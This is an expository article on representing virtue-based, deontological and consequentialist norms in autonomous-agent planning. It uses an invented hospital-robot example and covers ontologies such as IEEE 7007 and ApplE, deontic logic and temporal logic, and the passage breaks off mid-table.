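# Representing virtue-based, deontological and consequentialist norms in the planning of autonomous agents

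## What does it mean for a norm to restrict a robot's plans?

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. Many plan before they act, by searching a model of their surroundings for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. A planner that looks only for the quickest sequence will sometimes pick one that nobody would accept from a human worker. Researchers in machine ethics, a field spanning computer science and moral philosophy, try to prevent this by writing moral requirements in a form that a machine can check. They have drawn most of these requirements from deontological ethics, which concerns acts themselves; consequentialism, which concerns outcomes; and virtue ethics, which concerns the character of whoever acts. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machines with an ethical component,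 either already built or specified in enough detail for others to build.

### States, actions and plans

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a patient, but an obstruction blocks the corridor. The planner's model is a list of variables with values: the robot's position is the pharmacy, the corridor is not clear, and the medicine is on board. A state is a complete assignment of values to the variables. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Driving down the corridor requires that the robot be at the pharmacy and the corridor be clear, and its effect is that the robot is at the ward. Anything the effects do not mention stays the same. The goal, "medicine delivered", is only a partial description, so many different states satisfy it. This way of writing actions goes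 back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a final state. The planner checks a candidate by stepping through it. If the preconditions of the first action hold in the starting state s₀, applying the action gives a new state s₁. The second action is then applied to s₁, and so on up to the final state sₙ. "Drive, hand over" fails at the first action because the corridor is not clear. "Wait, drive, hand over" works only if the model also includes an event outside the robot's control, the removal of the obstruction at a known time. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* uses a planning language with such timed events and an empty action that stands for doing nothing. It reserves the word "plan" for sequences that reach the goal, but it also judges the empty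 sequence in cases where doing nothing leaves the goal unmet. The wider usage is surely better for ethics, since people can blame a robot for staying put.

All of this assumes that each action has one predictable result. When results are uncertain, the agent needs a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

### The admissible set

Even toy planning problems can have thousands of states, and the possible plans can be more numerous still, so a designer cannot go through them and strike out the bad ones by hand. The designer writes a test instead. A norm is a requirement that an agent's plans ought to satisfy, and for a planner it amounts to a test that a plan either passes or fails. If Π is the set of possible plans and N the set of norms in force, the admissible set is

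Adm(N) = { π ∈ Π : π passes every norm in N }.

The definition does not specify what the test depends on. The test may depend on the individual actions in π, on the final state alone, or on how π compares with other plans in Π.

If several plans satisfy the norms, the robot needs a further criterion, such as a score, a cost or the time taken, to choose among them. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) treats a norm as a hard constraint, a condition that no gain elsewhere can offset. Norms define an "acceptable region" of state-action pairs, and each pair is either inside it or outside. Conduct can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree, so values serve as objectives, and the agent picks the action that scores best within the region.

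Some norms cannot be applied to one state-action pair at a time. Lindner and colleagues explain why using utilitarian reasoning, which aims at the greatest total good. Judging each action in isolation on that basis would mean forbidding every action that temporarily lowers utility, even those needed to reach a much better final state. A robot that interrupts a busy nurse does a little harm before it brings a benefit, so the whole plan must be evaluated to account for both.

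Norms and preconditions are easy to confuse because both limit what the planner may put in a plan. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates physical constraints, which an agent cannot violate, from norms, which it can violate but may be sanctioned for doing so. For example, the hospital robot is physically able to drive through a patient's room even if a norm forbids it, but it cannot drive through the obstruction.

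A designer can remove that difference on purpose by deleting the forbidden transitions from the agent's model, so that the search never considers them. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, describes this as the simplest way to enforce a prohibition. To enforce an obligation, the designer deletes every transition except the required one. This takes little effort, and Bench-Capon considers it adequate for small regulated systems such as electronic marketplaces, where the designer can foresee every situation. However, the agent cannot break a rule even in an unforeseen emergency where breaking it would be right. It also has no record of the rules it follows, so it can do little to explain its behaviour when something goes wrong.

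The alternative is to keep the norms apart from the physics and have the agent consult them before acting. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, call such norms "guard rails". In their example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After marrying, she tells it that it may inform her husband of her prescriptions, and once she has children, that it must share her health conditions with them. The agent executes a plan only if it can prove that the plan is permissible under Karli's current norms. Although Karli says the agent "must" tell her children, her instruction doesn't create an intention to tell them. It only makes telling them permissible when the agent comes up with a plan to do so, and an agent that never comes up with one breaks no norm. A test on complete plans can be stricter, because it can also reject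 a plan that omits a required act.

A planner also needs a default for acts that no norm covers. These acts are acceptable under a permissive default and unacceptable under a restrictive one. Olson and colleagues find the restrictive default more reasonable for sharing sensitive information and the permissive one more reasonable for acts like walking or sitting. Under a permissive default, each new prohibition shrinks the admissible set or leaves it unchanged, whereas under a restrictive default the set starts empty and permissions enlarge it.

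The set of permissible options can also be empty. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes a "deontic filter" for selecting the permissible options and allows for true moral dilemmas, in which none is permissible. Sileno and Zurek likewise treat an empty region as the sign of an unresolved conflict between norms.

### Three families of ethical theory

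Tolmeijer and colleagues introduce the three theories with an example set on the subway. A group of teenagers harasses an elderly man, and a woman comes to his aid. Adherents of all three theories approve of her action, but for different reasons.

A consequentialist approves because she brought about the greatest overall well-being, as sparing the man pain and humiliation outweighs the teenagers' amusement. On this view, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Act utilitarians apply this standard to each act separately, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules. A rule utilitarian can therefore approve an act that does less good than some alternative, provided it follows a rule that does the most good overall. Nearly all the consequentialist machines in the survey take the act utilitarian approach. An old objection is that nobody can calculate all the consequences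 of an act. Bench-Capon replies that Jeremy Bentham offered the principle of utility as a criterion for judging actions and did not expect people to do the calculation before each one. That reply is probably more useful for humans than for planners, since a planner needs a procedure for choosing actions.

Deontologists judge the moral worth of an act by whether it conforms to rules. For them, the woman acted well because she complied with a duty to help people in distress, and her action would have been no worse if it had turned out badly through no fault of hers. Immanuel Kant derived such rules from the demand that one act only on precepts one could will as universal law, and John Rawls derived them from the terms of a suitable social contract. Giving rules to a computer is harder than it seems. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that in practice every exception has to be written into the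 rule, which can become extremely long, and that two rules may conflict.

Virtue ethics is the oldest of the three, with roots in Plato, Aristotle and Confucius. A virtue ethicist sees benevolence and courage in what the woman did. Dignum (2017) writes in *Responsible Autonomy* that to act rightly is to do what someone of virtuous character would do in the same situation. Virtue ethicists recognise many kinds of moral reason and use practical wisdom (*phronesis*) to weigh them in each case. Machines built on this theory are rare. It is unclear what a machine's character would be, or whether a machine can have one, and an observer cannot infer a virtue from a few actions without knowing the reasons behind them. Bench-Capon found so few examples that he devised a model in which virtues are preferences between values or needs.

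The survey also lists particularism, the view that no general principle holds across all situations. Particularists treat moral rules as rough guides at best, so a designer who adopts their view has little to write down as a norm.

### How thin the encodings are

When a designer turns an ethical theory into a test on plans, the test leaves out much of the theory. Bench-Capon has in mind agents that are "weakly ethical", meaning that they behave in a way people would consider ethical in a human being but do no ethical reasoning of their own. The designer chooses the rules for a deontological agent, supplies the utility function for a consequentialist one, and decides which traits count as virtues, and how they rank, for a virtue-based one. Bench-Capon acknowledges that the agent may embody a "rather thin version" of the approach. For example, a Kantian follows the moral law for its own sake,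 and only the designer could be doing that here.

In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but he is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. A Kantian would say that he acted wrongly, but a test that searches his plan for false statements would miss this because what he told her was true.

Some ethical theories lose more than others when they are translated into a planning model. According to Dignum, consequentialist deliberation concentrates on an action's outcome, deontological deliberation on its compatibility with an imperative, and virtue-ethical deliberation on whether virtue motivates it. A planning model represents actions and outcomes but almost nothing about motives, unless the goal counts as one. Virtue ethics is therefore likely to lose the most, followed closely by the Kantian concern for intentions.

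Bench-Capon defends weakly ethical agents on the practical grounds that people need ethical agents now and weakly ethical ones are already feasible, while strongly ethical ones may be a long way off. Sileno and Zurek similarly concede that their models of the ethical traditions are simplified by design. This compromise seems reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the output of an encoding for what Kant or Aristotle would have concluded.

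### Act values and fact values

A bare planning model contains no moral information. It represents both "corridor clear" and "patient dead" as values of variables. Dignum therefore asks for representation languages rich enough to link an agent's actions and domain knowledge to whatever a given theory treats as its central value. Lindner and colleagues make such a link with a single function, u, which assigns a number to every action the agent can perform and every fact that can hold in the world. An action's number, called its act value, measures how good or bad the action is in itself. A fact's number is called its fact value. Negative numbers mean morally bad, zero means indifferent, and positive numbers mean good. Lindner and colleagues allow any real number, rather than only −1, 0 and 1, because utilitarian reasoning needs degrees of good and bad.

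The value of an outcome is the sum of the fact values in the final state:

u(sₙ) = Σ u(f), taken over all facts f that hold in sₙ.

Act values are not part of this sum and need not agree with it. Lindner and colleagues deliberately allow an action with bad effects to have a non-negative act value, because for a deontologist actions are good or bad regardless of what they lead to. A modeller who wants the two to agree has to choose the values accordingly.

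Their versions of two well-known thought experiments show what the separation achieves. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it kills one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Lindner and colleagues give the survival of the five a fact value of 5 and their death −5; for the one man the values are 1 and −1. In both problems, intervening therefore leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. As far as outcomes go, the two cases are identical. The moral difference that many people feel between them enters the model partly through the act values, 0 for pulling the lever and −1 for pushing the man. (The model also records whether the man's death is a means of saving the five, which is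 a matter of cause and effect and not of act values.)

Only facts that still hold at the end of a plan count towards the sum. If a robot enters a private room and leaves again, the intrusion isn't counted unless the designer's description of the case includes a lasting fact such as "privacy breached".

### The hospital robot's five plans

The blocked corridor leaves the robot with five possible plans. The robot, the plans and all the numbers are invented. Lying and entering a room without consent each have an act value of −1, and every other act has a value of 0.

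| Plan | What the robot does | Acts with a negative act value | Facts in the final state, with fact values | Sum of fact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waits until the corridor is clear, then delivers | None | Medicine delivered 20 minutes late: +4 | 4 |
| B | Crosses a patient's room without consent | Entering without consent: −1 | Medicine delivered on time: +10; privacy breached: −1 | 9 |
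| C | Raises a false alarm to clear the way | Lying: −1 | Medicine delivered on time: +10 | 10 |
| D | Truthfully asks a nurse for help | None | Medicine delivered 5 minutes late: +9; another patient kept waiting: −1 | 8 |
| E | Stays put | None | Medicine not delivered: 0 | 0 |

The intrusion in plan B appears twice, once as an act and once as a fact, but the sum in the last column includes only the fact's value, so the intrusion isn't double counted. Plan C is less realistic. In practice, a false alarm would frighten patients and pull staff away from their work, and a careful modeller would give those facts negative values. The table omits them, so the lie in plan C is bad as an act but doesn't lower the value of the outcome, which keeps the two kinds of value separate.

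The modeller also chooses how to record lateness. Plan A's late delivery counts as a single good fact worth 4, where prompt delivery would be worth 10. The modeller could instead have recorded two facts, "medicine delivered" at +10 and "patient left without medicine for 20 minutes" at −6. The sum would still be 4, but the final state would then contain a fact with a negative value, and the plan could fare differently under a norm against harmful facts. Similarly, plan E's undelivered medicine has a value of 0, but a modeller who regarded a missed dose as a harm would give it a negative value.

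## How can a machine record a norm, its type and the plans it governs?

A planner can apply a norm to the hospital robot's five plans only if the norm is in a form the planner can read. To apply a norm against lying, the planner also needs a record that raising a false alarm is a kind of lying and that plan C contains a false alarm. Designers often store this information in an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them.

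### Classes, relations and axioms

A class is a kind of thing, such as Plan, Action or Norm. A relation connects members of classes, as when a plan *contains* an action. An axiom is a statement that limits how anyone may interpret the classes and relations. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) write in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* that the purpose of recording these is to make explicit what practitioners in a field already assume.

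A designer could give the hospital robot two axioms:

FalseAlarm ⊑ Lying

DeceptivePlan ≡ Plan ⊓ ∃contains.Lying

A designer can record that every false alarm is a lie and define a deceptive plan as one that contains at least one lie. If the designer also records that plan C contains a false alarm, a program called a reasoner can derive that plan C is deceptive. A norm against lying then doesn't have to list false alarms, forged messages and invented excuses separately. Someone still has to decide that a false alarm counts as a lie, but that decision is recorded in one place where others can inspect it.

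The two axioms use the notation of description logic, the basis of the Web Ontology Language (OWL). Relations in OWL connect two things at a time. Common Logic, an international standard for logical languages, is more expressive because it has the power of first-order logic. Its relations can connect three or more things, and its statements can combine "every" and "some" freely. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) adds if-then rules to OWL. When all the conditions of a rule hold, the reasoner adds the rule's conclusion to its facts.

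### The IEEE 7007 standard

The engineering association IEEE (2021) published an ontology, numbered 7007-2021, for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems. Its definitions are written in a text format for Common Logic, with diagrams and plain-language explanations. A small top-level ontology covers general concepts such as agents, events and situations. Four others cover norms and ethical principles; data privacy; transparency and accountability; and the handling of ethical violations.

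One of Houghtaling and colleagues' examples for the transparency part closely resembles the hospital robot. A head nurse asks a delivery robot why a patient didn't get a medicine on time. The robot may answer from data about its own task (another nurse cancelled the order) or about its surroundings (the medicine was unavailable), and it can support the answer with nurses' logs or inventory files.

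The part on norms and ethical principles treats norms and ethical theories as descriptions of processes. An ethical theory prescribes norms, and a norm describes how agents should or should not act. The agent has a plan repertoire, a stock of available plans. It perceives a situation, selects a plan that suits the situation, and performs actions that implement the plan. *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2021) lists the main relations in this chain. They could apply to the hospital robot as follows.

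| Relation | Invented hospital example |
|---|---|
| subscribes to | The robot subscribes to a code of nursing duties. |
| constrains plans for | The code constrains the robot's plans by excluding any that contain a lie. |
| selects plans from | The robot selects plan D from its repertoire of five. |
| satisfies | The truthful request in plan D satisfies the norm against lying. |

Houghtaling and colleagues also describe plans, as well as agents, as subscribing to theories. A single robot could therefore have some plans that subscribe to a code of medical duty and others that subscribe to a different theory.

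The standard distinguishes a plan, which is an abstract description, from the actions an agent performs, which are events in space and time. The designer can compare the actions listed in a plan with the norms before the robot moves, but a norm violation is an event, and a monitor (a person, another robot or a component of the same robot) detects it when it happens. The hospital robot could choose a plan that satisfies every norm and still violate one by taking a wrong turn into a patient's room.

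A repertoire is easiest to handle when designers write the plans in advance and can check each one. If the planner composes new plans as it searches, the designer would probably have to attach norms to classes of actions and let the reasoner classify each new plan, as with the deceptive plan above. The plans not ruled out would form the admissible set.

### How the type of a norm enters the record

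The standard's vocabulary is most detailed for deontological norms. Houghtaling and colleagues name a Deontological Norm class, and their worked example uses an Obligation Norm and a Prohibition Norm, both described as deontological. They describe no corresponding class for consequentialist or virtue-based norms. The standard does have a general class of ethical theories, and designers may add subclasses for the missing types, but these would fit less well. A prohibition constrains a particular action, whereas a requirement that the final state be worth at least 8 concerns no single action, so a designer would have to attach it to the whole plan or to the state the plan leads to.

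*ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025), an ontology of applied ethics, has a class for each family of norms. These classes are Consequentialism, Deontology and VirtueEthics, all subclasses of NormativeEthics. Consequentialism is linked to an action's consequences, while Deontology concerns the action itself and the principles it upholds or violates. Aijaz and colleagues found virtues hard to break down into discrete items, so they use the agent's moral intention instead.

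They also wanted an axiom to keep the families apart:

Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥

They read the axiom as meaning that no two of the three classes overlap. It means only that no theory belongs to all three, so a theory could still belong to two. Separating the classes fully would take an axiom for each pair. Slips like this are easy to make, and a reasoner will not detect them because the weaker axiom is consistent.

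ApplE combines the three families of norms when it evaluates an action. A SWRL rule multiplies scores for the severity, utility and duration of a consequence, then adds scores for the agent's intention, the principle violated and the principle upheld. If the total is below zero, the action counts as morally wrong. In the test case, a doctor gives a teenager thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin after dental surgery, against policy but with good intentions, and the patient becomes addicted. The rule classifies the prescription as wrong. However, because the scores are added, a good enough intention or consequence can offset a violated principle. ApplE records which theory each consideration comes from, but this label doesn't affect how the consideration counts. A designer who wants a prohibition to act as a hard constraint needs a different rule.

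A machine can also record a norm's type without a label. In *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues built an OWL vocabulary that covers both consequentialist and deontological work on human values. For consequentialist proposals, they attach the measure of value to the paths a system may follow once certain norms are in force. For deontological proposals, they attach it to the norms themselves, each of which promotes or demotes a value to some degree. This is probably more useful to a planner than a label, because it shows whether to examine the states a plan passes through or the norm itself.

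### Two norms for a flood-rescue robot

Houghtaling and colleagues illustrate the IEEE vocabulary with a robot that assists human rescue teams during floods. The robot recommends plans and actions under two norms: an obligation to deploy emergency services to any area at high risk of flooding, and a prohibition against evacuating people into an unsafe area.

The designer first extends the standard's classes. An emergency-response plan, for example, becomes a subclass of the standard's Agent Plan, so that whatever the standard's axioms require of agent plans also applies to it. The designer then enters particular things and facts about them, such as an area named "wobegon" that lies within a larger area and is at high risk. Finally, each norm becomes a SWRL rule. In simplified notation, with x for an area, a for an evacuation action and n for the prohibition, the second rule is:

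unsafe(x) ∧ destination(a, x) ∧ constrains(n, a) → activated(n) ∧ disabled(a)

Suppose the robot is considering moving residents to a school, and a report arrives that the school is unsafe. The school is the destination of the evacuation, and the prohibition constrains that action, so all three conditions hold. The reasoner adds the facts that the prohibition is "activated" and the evacuation is "disabled". These facts prevent the evacuation only if the planner checks for the "disabled" mark and leaves out any action that carries it. The designer also has to represent evacuating to the school and evacuating to a hilltop as separate actions, or the mark will block both.

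The rule applies only if the area is explicitly stated to be unsafe. If nobody has assessed the school, the first condition fails and the evacuation stays available by default. A restrictive default seems wiser for evacuations, but it is hard to write in SWRL, which cannot express "not known to be safe".

A rule of the same form could activate the first norm whenever an area is at high risk. But this norm is an obligation, so disabling an action would not enforce it. The planner has to detect when the complete plan contains no deployment to the area.

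### Limits of the standard and of its translation

According to Houghtaling and colleagues, IEEE 7007 prescribes no particular norms or ethical theories and no method of implementing them. The standard has a class for ethical dilemmas, for instance, but leaves others to decide what to do about them. According to GlobalSpec's *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2021), a catalogue entry for the document, users must find the applicable ethical criteria themselves, and conforming to the standard doesn't amount to complying with the law. Two hospital robots could both use the vocabulary correctly even if only one had a norm against lying to patients.

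The standard's axioms don't allow anyone to hold an autonomous system acting alone responsible for a violation. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that such a system has neither legal personality nor moral agency, and that people took part in building and deploying it. If a care robot fails to dispense medicine on time because of a faulty component, for example, responsibility may fall on the company that designed it.

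Many designers know OWL better than Common Logic, so Houghtaling and colleagues also translated the standard into OWL. The translation is only approximate. For instance, the original relation "consents to" connects three things, but an OWL relation can connect only two. A modeller can represent consent in OWL by creating an object for the act of consent and linking the person, the data and the recipient to it. OWL can express all the standard's concepts and relations but not all its axioms, so an OWL reasoner may accept a description that the original axioms would rule out.

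OWL also treats missing information as unknown rather than false, which can surprise people who want to check plans. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, with an ontology for military robots that they developed independently of the IEEE standard. They represent a mission as a graph of goals, where the next goal depends on whether the robot succeeds, fails for good, or recognises that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The ontology also records which vehicles can carry out which goals and which constraints they can recognise, and a reasoner uses these facts to check that no execution of the mission breaks a constraint.

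OWL assumes that some facts about the world may be unknown, which makes it poorly suited to detecting missed obligations. If an axiom requires every delivery plan to include an identity check and the hospital robot's plan lists none, the reasoner reports no error and infers that the plan contains an unrecorded check. OWL also allows one thing to have two names, so if an axiom permits only one supervising nurse per delivery and the record lists two, the reasoner may infer that they are the same person. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL as a replacement for OWL because SHACL is designed to check whether data have a required form.

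IEEE still listed 7007-2021 as an active standard in November 2026. The working group had one authorised follow-up project, P7007.1, to define and classify the risks of AI systems using terms consistent with the original standard. Published applications of IEEE 7007 are hard to find. Aijaz and colleagues compared ApplE with six earlier ontologies in 2025 but did not include IEEE 7007.

### Theories as interchangeable modules

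An ontology can record that a robot subscribes to utilitarianism without enabling the robot to work out what a utilitarian would do. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, wanted the program to derive the verdict itself. They criticise an earlier logic program that contained a rule against intentional killing but left the moral reasoning to the programmer, who had to state for each action whether it amounted to intentional killing.

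Their framework has four models. The action model holds the initial facts and the preconditions and effects of events, and it simulates what happens when an agent acts. The causal model traces which events follow from which. Neither of these contains any ethics. The model of the Good assigns good or bad to events, with weights, and the model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the last two with a starving orphan who steals an apple. A theory of the good may count stealing as bad, while a theory of the right permits this theft.

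If F is a framework made up of the models A, C, G and R, the permissible members of a set of actions are

Permissible(F, Acts) = { α ∈ Acts : A, C, G, R ⊨ permissible(α) }.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right follows from the models on its left. The definition has the same form as that of the admissible set, except that it collects single actions instead of plans. The framework uses Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming that can treat a statement as true by default and withdraw it when contrary information arrives. An action is permissible under a principle unless the program can prove it impermissible.

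A fact is a consequence of an event that brings it about, and an event is a consequence of any fact that is one of its preconditions, provided that the fact and the event both occur. In the hospital robot's plan C, the false alarm clears the corridor, and a clear corridor is a precondition for driving to the ward, so the drive is a consequence of the alarm. This definition of causation is broad, since it treats a condition that only makes an event possible the same as one that triggers it.

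Berreby and colleagues tested the framework on the case of a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments, each for a group of 100 patients. They first defined the good as helpfulness, so that a cure counts as +1, a death as −1 and an unchanged patient as 0. They then redefined the good as respect for the right to life. Every event that involves patients without violating that right is now good, so an unchanged patient also counts as +1.

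| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Patients who die | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Patients unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Net good, with helpfulness as the good | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Net good, with the right to life as the good | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the highest total. It selects Gamma under the first definition and Alpha under the second, although the facts, the causal links and the utilitarian rule are the same. The choice changes because, when everyone who survives counts as a good, the total is 100 minus twice the number of deaths, so the cures no longer affect the ranking. Across the eight principles that Berreby and colleagues tested, replacing the model of the Good changed four of the 24 verdicts. A rule against killing forbade all three treatments under both models, because it depends on what an action causes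 and not on the weights.

The framework thus lets a designer identify which assumption a verdict depends on, which is difficult with ApplE's single sum. However, Berreby and colleagues modelled only consequentialist and deontological principles, not virtue ethics, and they handled intention only implicitly. Each simulation assesses one action, and they left plans of several actions to future work.

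In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) propose a simpler kind of module. They argue that a machine with one built-in theory will act against the views of everyone who holds another, so it should be able to load the theory of the person or organisation it acts for. Their scheme, Genet, has three layers: a template for ethical theories in general, base theories such as utilitarianism, and a particular user's version of a base theory. The files are in XML, a common format for structured data, and the scheme also has an OWL version.

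A Genet file names the agent on whose behalf the machine reasons and the kinds of beings that deserve moral consideration. A true/false field records whether the theory is consequentialist. The file also lists the theory's principles, each of which specifies an act or a result, whether it is good or bad, and whom it concerns. Utilitarianism has five principles, drawn from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Egoism has the same five, but they concern only the agent. Users can adjust some theories. For example, they may add commandments to the Christian version of divine command theory but not remove any. They may not alter the two Kantian principles.

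Rautenbach and Keet consider the case of Mia, an injured alcoholic who is drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. On their egoist reading, the robot should refuse because the drink would harm her health. The file also sets an intoxication threshold, and because Mia is above it, her request creates no obligation. On their Kantian reading, refusing is wrong because the robot would treat her as a means to its own goal of healing her. The Ten Commandments, as they encode them, leave both options open.

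Genet stores the theory but computes none of these verdicts, so a separate reasoner has to construct the argument. The principles are short strings such as "lie" and "kill", with no definition that a planner could apply. To judge plan C by the principle against lying, the hospital robot would still need an axiom like the one that classifies a false alarm as a lie. If two principles conflict, the scheme supports only reporting the conflict to the user.

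None of the four theories that Rautenbach and Keet modelled is virtue-based. The true/false field would record the type of a virtue theory only as "false", the same as for Kantianism and divine command theory. Rautenbach and Keet also considered only the morality of actions, because they thought including intentions and desires would overcomplicate the task.

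## How does a deontological norm rule out plans?

The simplest encoding of a deontological norm uses only act values. Under the deontological principle of Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible if every action in it is good or neutral in itself. For a plan with the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, the test is

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i from 0 to n − 1.

The planner reads through the plan once and rejects it at the first act with a negative value. It never adds act values together, so a good act can't make up for a bad one and the norm works as a hard constraint. Under this test, pulling the lever in the trolley problem passes and pushing the man off the footbridge fails, although the outcomes are equally good. Lindner and colleagues reuse the test as the first condition of double effect, a principle about harmful side effects.

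For the hospital robot, the test rules out plan B, which includes entering a room without consent, and plan C, which includes a lie. Plans A, D and E remain. Plan C has the best outcome of the five, but the test does not depend on outcomes.

Plan E passes because staying put involves no bad act, so the test cannot express a duty to act. Giving a negative value to the empty action, which stands for doing nothing, would rule out plan E, but it would also rule out plan A, in which the robot does nothing until the corridor is clear. An act value also stays the same in all circumstances. If entering a room is wrong without consent and harmless with it, the designer has to model these as two separate actions.

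### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, can express duties directly. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of the field, trace it to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. He treated obligation as a relative of necessity. Just as "possible" means "not necessarily not", "permitted" means "not obligatory that not". With O for "it ought to be that" and P for "it is permissible that", the best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, has this definition and two axioms:

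Pp ↔ ¬O¬p

K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → Pp

Forbidding p means making its negation obligatory, written O¬p. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, and together with axiom K it makes every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory too. Whatever is necessary is true, but logicians did not carry this principle over to obligation, because people and robots can fail to do what they ought to do.

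Op is true if p holds in all ideal alternatives to the actual world, where everything goes as the norms require, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. A planner can treat its admissible plans as the ideal alternatives. An act is then obligatory if every admissible plan contains it, permitted if at least one does, and forbidden if none does. When only plans A, D and E remain, lying is forbidden and asking a nurse is permitted, but delivering the medicine isn't obligatory because plan E omits it. Axiom D then means that at least one plan must be admissible.

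The definition of P has a permissive default built in, so a designer who prefers a restrictive one has to record permissions separately.

### Norms over the course of a plan

An obligation to deliver the medicine is of little use unless the planner can tell when the robot has met it. Temporal logic has operators for this. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, note that a version for finite sequences often suits planning better than the original, infinite one, because a planner's tasks have to end. Its main operators are:

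- always(p): p holds now and in every later state.
- eventually(p): p holds now or in some later state.
- next(p): p holds in the state after this one.
- p until q: q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

A plan satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the plan's starting state. The duty to deliver is written as eventually(delivered), which plans A to D satisfy and plan E doesn't. Adding the prohibitions on lying and on entering without consent leaves only A and D. Because each plan is finite, it has a last state, by which the patient either has the medicine or doesn't. On an infinite run, a robot could postpone the delivery forever without reaching a moment at which it had clearly failed.

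De Giacomo and colleagues list formulas for many common requirements, taken from a standard planning language and a language for business processes. Several suit the hospital robot.

| Pattern | Formula | Invented hospital norm |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | eventually(p) | The patient receives the medicine. |
| Absence | ¬eventually(p) | The robot never lies. |
| Response | always(p → eventually(q)) | If the robot enters a room without consent, it reports this afterwards. |
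| Precedence | (¬q until p) ∨ always(¬q) | The robot hands nothing over before it has checked the patient's identity. |

They prefer to write such requirements in the past tense where this is natural, as in "whenever the robot hands over medicine, it has already checked the patient's identity". The planner can evaluate a past-tense formula on the part of the plan it has built so far, without considering every way the plan might continue.

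The formulas describe facts, so to forbid an act the designer needs a fact that records it, such as "the robot has just lied". Forbidding a state can rule out more than forbidding the act that leads to it. A ban on being in a patient's room, unlike a ban on entering it, applies to a robot that someone has pushed inside. Duties can also require either a state or an act. If the nurse in plan D carries the medicine the last few metres, the plan satisfies "the medicine is delivered" but not "the robot hands over the medicine". The second version would leave only plan A. The hospital surely wants the first, though it brings the norm closer to a requirement on outcomes.

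A robot that enters a room and then leaves violates the norm always(¬in room), so the designer doesn't need to add a lasting fact, "privacy breached", to detect the intrusion.

Duties differ in how long they last. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, distinguishes achievement obligations, which an agent must fulfil at least once while they are in force, from maintenance obligations, which it must fulfil at every moment. Delivering medicine is an achievement obligation, and most prohibitions are maintenance obligations. A deadline ends the period in which an achievement obligation can be met. If each step of the plan takes a minute, "within two minutes" becomes

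delivered ∨ next(delivered) ∨ next(next(delivered)),

and longer deadlines need more terms. A norm that tolerates ten minutes' delay would leave only plan D, because plan A is 20 minutes late. If the norm tolerates no delay at all, only plans B and C meet it, and the prohibitions rule out both.

### Exceptions and explicit permissions

Governatori doubts that temporal logic can represent real norms. An agent can break a norm and then compensate for the breach, and an explicit permission can override a prohibition. He invented a privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the information is destroyed before anyone accesses it. The third forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

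Exceptions are easier to represent. To let a court order override the first prohibition, the modeller makes it apply only when there is no order, so always(¬collect) becomes ¬order → always(¬collect).

Permission is harder to represent. In deontic logic, permission (P) is the counterpart of obligation (O), and in temporal logic "eventually" is the counterpart of "always", so Governatori wrote "permitted" as "eventually". He then considered an organisation that never has a court order, collects personal and medical information at the same moment, and destroys the personal information afterwards. This sequence satisfies all his formulas, but the roughly one dozen legal professionals he consulted, including high court judges, all said that collecting the medical information was illegal.

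Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. An agent may be permitted to do something that it never does. Governatori's version of the third section has a related defect. It amounts to "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information", which places no limit on medical information once someone has collected personal information. Alechina and colleagues wrote formulas that sort every possible course of events into one of three groups:

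| Group | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | always(order ∨ (¬collect ∧ ¬medical)) |
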